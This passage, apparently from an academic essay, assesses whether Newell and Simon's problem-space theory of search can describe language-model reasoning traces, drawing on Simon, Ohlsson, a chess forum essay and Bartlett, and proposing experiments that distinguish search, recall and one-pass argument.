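Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, argued that the theory of search could handle problems like the library's without any new kind of process. He listed six marks of a well-structured problem:

- There is a definite test for any proposed solution, and a machine could carry it out.
- A problem space can represent the start, the goal and every other state the solver might reach or consider.
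- It can also represent every move the solver might consider, legal or not.
- It has room for anything the solver might learn about the problem.
- If the solver acts in the outside world, the space represents the effects of those actions accurately.
- All of this takes a practicable amount of computation.

Simon thought that hardly any real problem has all six features of a well-structured problem. Even in chess, the best move is well defined only in principle. A player has to estimate which move is best, and faces a new problem after each of the opponent's replies.

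Simon's main example is an architect designing a house, who starts with little more than a budget and a number of rooms. Nobody could list all the possible structures and materials in advance, since they might include ice or camel hides. The architect fills in the requirements during the work. When planning the heating, for instance, the architect recalls that it has to keep the house at 70°F when it is −5°F outside, and then considers various fuels. For a while, the architect is working on a well-defined problem with a test for solutions. He describes the whole task as "well structured in the small, but ill structured in the large".

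In this account, a problem solver like the General Problem Solver alternates with a retrieval system. The retrieval system detects features of the current situation and brings related goals, requirements and alternatives from memory, which changes the problem space. Simon says they alternate because the solver can use only a little information at a time, so most of its stored knowledge is irrelevant at any given moment. He found the same pattern in a description of how the British navy designed battleships. About fourteen departments helped decide the details, and each worked on a fairly clear problem of its own.

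The library trace fits this account reasonably well. Lines 1 to 3 cover three options and a budget. Line 4 introduces a doubt, line 5 a new option, and line 7 a decision about what the goal means. An analyst following Simon would draw several small graphs and record what changed between them.

The account also makes testable predictions. Simon expected a finished design to violate some requirements that it had met earlier, because the designer attends to one part at a time. Line 8 of the library trace includes no check that two extra evenings fit the budget. A researcher could count how often a model's final plan breaks a limit stated in its own trace. Simon also expected the order of work to affect the result, as when an architect designs the front of a house before the floor plan. A researcher could start some traces with costs and others with what teenagers want, and compare the recommendations.

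The account doesn't specify how long a well-structured stretch must last, which is a weakness. If the problem space can change after every sentence, each stretch contains a single step, and the account fits any text. In the library trace, the longest stretch is three lines.

It also leaves much of the work to retrieval. Simon conceded that solvers put a lot of effort into structuring a problem, but he and Newell argued against the stronger claim that all the real problem solving happens there. If it did, they replied, someone given several similar tasks in a row would find only the first one a problem. This is a good answer for puzzles, but people usually ask for advice about a particular situation only once.

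### Ohlsson on the loss of a definition

Ohlsson, who used Newell and Simon's method in his own research, argues that the term "problem space" was watered down to mean "context" as it spread. In the original method, a researcher inferred a problem space and a set of rules from a protocol, then ran the rules as a program and compared its path with the person's. If the program failed to run or took another path, the explanation was wrong, whereas a claim about someone's "context" can't be tested this way.

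One of his examples shows how much the loose sense leaves out. People are given clues about the order of some colored blocks in a stack and have to say which block is immediately below the blue one. Some picture the whole stack and read off the answer, while others use the clues one at a time to eliminate answers. Everyone has the same context, but a state is a partly built stack for the first group and a set of remaining answers for the second.

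Ohlsson gives several reasons why researchers abandoned the method. A single session could take 10 to 30 hours to analyze, and his own account of a four-minute protocol filled 46 pages. The results were also hard to combine, because people's strategies differ in kind and can't be averaged. Researchers turned to coding utterances and counting the codes, which discards the order of the utterances. Newell and Simon considered that order the main information in a protocol.

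The word "operator" has similarly taken on a looser meaning. *ReasonOps* reports seven "reasoning operators", including backtracking, inferring and hypothesizing, in 44,662 traces by 12 models. It finds them by grouping sentences by their first three tokens. Three language models sorted new samples into these groups with 70 to 76% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing among seven equally common groups, which suggests the groups are not arbitrary. But like the episode labels, they describe the functions of sentences and do not identify the states.

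Ohlsson doesn't recommend simply returning to the old method, because he thinks that fitting a program to every step of one person's session explains variations that are largely meaningless. Language models make this problem easier to handle because a researcher can collect a thousand traces from one model on the same question, fit the rules to half of them and test the rules on the rest. Newell couldn't have done this with S3, who would have remembered the answer.

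### Narrowing the options

The forum essay *Reasoning is not search* objects to the theory itself, at least as a description of human thought. Its author, a chess player, goes through a combination from an online game. The player was behind in material and wanted to attack White's king along the g-file. White could close it by moving a bishop to g3, so the player had to act at once.

Moving a rook would let the player's bishop attack White's queen. But after most rook moves, the queen could escape to h3 with check, and White could then play its bishop to g3. Only three rook moves prevented this. One of them let White exchange the queen for a rook and a bishop, so the player chose another, which sacrificed the rook. Twice more in the combination, which ended in checkmate, only one move met the player's requirements.

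The player was struck by how little of the thinking was tree search. Most of it went into finding constraints on the next move and then finding a move that satisfied them. Some constraints, such as the time left on the clock, came from outside the board. The essay argues that much human reasoning works this way, because enough constraints leave nothing to search. It also suggests that AI systems which rely on brute-force search will probably fall short on open-ended problems.

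A commenter replied that chess programs narrow their options too. With alpha-beta pruning, a program skips moves that can't change its choice, and if it examines good moves first, it has little of the tree left to search. The player answered that chess programs still search vastly more than people do, because people use structure specific to the problem, possibly structure they have never seen before.

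Problem-space theory allows a more direct reply. The state can be the set of moves still under consideration, together with what the player knows about them. Each constraint is then an operator that reduces the set, first from all the rook moves to three and then to two. A cryptarithmetic solver narrows the options in the same way by working out that R is odd, then that it is 7 or 9, then that it is 7. Newell and Simon counted this as heuristic search, so the essay's example shows only that the player didn't search like a chess program.

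The essay also describes some ordinary search. The player considers capturing a pawn with the bishop, imagines White's reply and rejects the capture. The constraints don't explain everything either, since the essay never gives the player's reason for passing over the third rook move.

Its argument about where constraints come from is stronger. Once the player had noticed that a bishop on g3 would close the file, checking the rook moves was fairly easy. An operator that shrinks a set of moves doesn't explain how the player noticed this. Simon would attribute it to the retrieval system, which the theory explains least. The doubt in line 4 of the library trace is a similar case.

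### If everything is search

If a growing tree and a shrinking set of options both count as searches, it is hard to find a text that doesn't. A weather forecast might read, "Rain until noon. The wind will drop in the afternoon. The evening will be dry." We can describe it as a search in which the state is what the forecaster has written so far, the operator is adding a sentence, and the goal is a complete forecast. This description would fit equally well if someone shuffled the sentences, so we learn nothing about the forecast by calling it a search.

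Ohlsson's defense of the theory strengthens this objection. He argues that any system that solves unfamiliar problems must search, because some of its choices will turn out to be wrong, and it can then only try something else or give up. He concludes that heuristic search isn't an empirical hypothesis. If he is right, we learn nothing new by finding a search in a successful trace.

But the argument depends on two conditions that open-ended questions may not meet. First, the problem has to be unfamiliar, and a model has probably read many suggestions for attracting teenagers to libraries. Second, the solver has to find out that a choice was wrong, and without a goal test, a model can stop at its first plan and never see a sign of failure. So it is unclear whether a given piece of advice came from a search.

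Bartlett (1978), in *A Metatheoretical Basis for Interpretations of Problem-Solving Behavior*, pointed out that rules can describe a process accurately without being the rules it follows. Even if a program made a machine ride a bicycle exactly as a child does, we couldn't conclude that the child was following that program.

The claim becomes testable again when the analyst defines the states and operators before coding the trace, as the cryptarithmetic researchers did. For the library question, a state could be the options still open, the criteria adopted and the judgments made so far. The five operators could be adding an option, adding a criterion, judging an option, dropping an option and combining two options. The forecast doesn't fit this scheme, because it has no options or criteria. The library trace mostly fits, but lines 4 and 7 match none of the operators, and the analyst has to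 count them as failures instead of inventing two more operators.

Describing a trace as a search should also predict the model's behavior better than rival descriptions do. One rival is recall, in which the model reproduces a familiar answer and adds some discussion. Another is one-pass argument, in which the model settles on a conclusion early and then supports it, mentioning alternatives only to dismiss them. *TRACE* analyzes traces as arguments, using the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's theory of how people support claims and a framework for thinking about one's own thinking. On 26,300 question-and-answer samples from seven reasoning models, its scores correlated strongly with benchmark accuracy, so an account of traces can be informative without treating them as searches.

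These descriptions lead to different expectations:

| Experiment | Search | Recall | One-pass argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the model answer without a trace | The answer often changes | Same answer | Usually the same answer |
| Interrupt the trace and force an answer | The answer changes as the model judges options | Same answer throughout | Same answer from early on |
| Reverse a judgment partway through | The choice often changes | Same choice | Same choice, with new reasons |

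*Understanding reasoning with thought anchors and probes* describes the second experiment on court cases, which interrupts the reasoning with the word "VERDICT:" to see whether the model is leaning toward "innocent" or "guilty". Models often switched between the two late in the trace, which suggests that they neither recalled the verdict nor settled on it at the start.

A change of verdict is weaker evidence for search, because someone who goes through the evidence once, item by item, can also change their mind without comparing alternatives or returning to an earlier point. And if a model is close to undecided, forced verdicts will sometimes flip by chance, so a researcher would need to repeat the interruption many times at the same place. The third experiment would be more informative, since it could show whether a particular judgment caused the change, but the right judgment to reverse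 may be difficult to find. On these court cases, different measures of which sentences mattered overlapped little, although such measures had largely agreed on mathematics problems.
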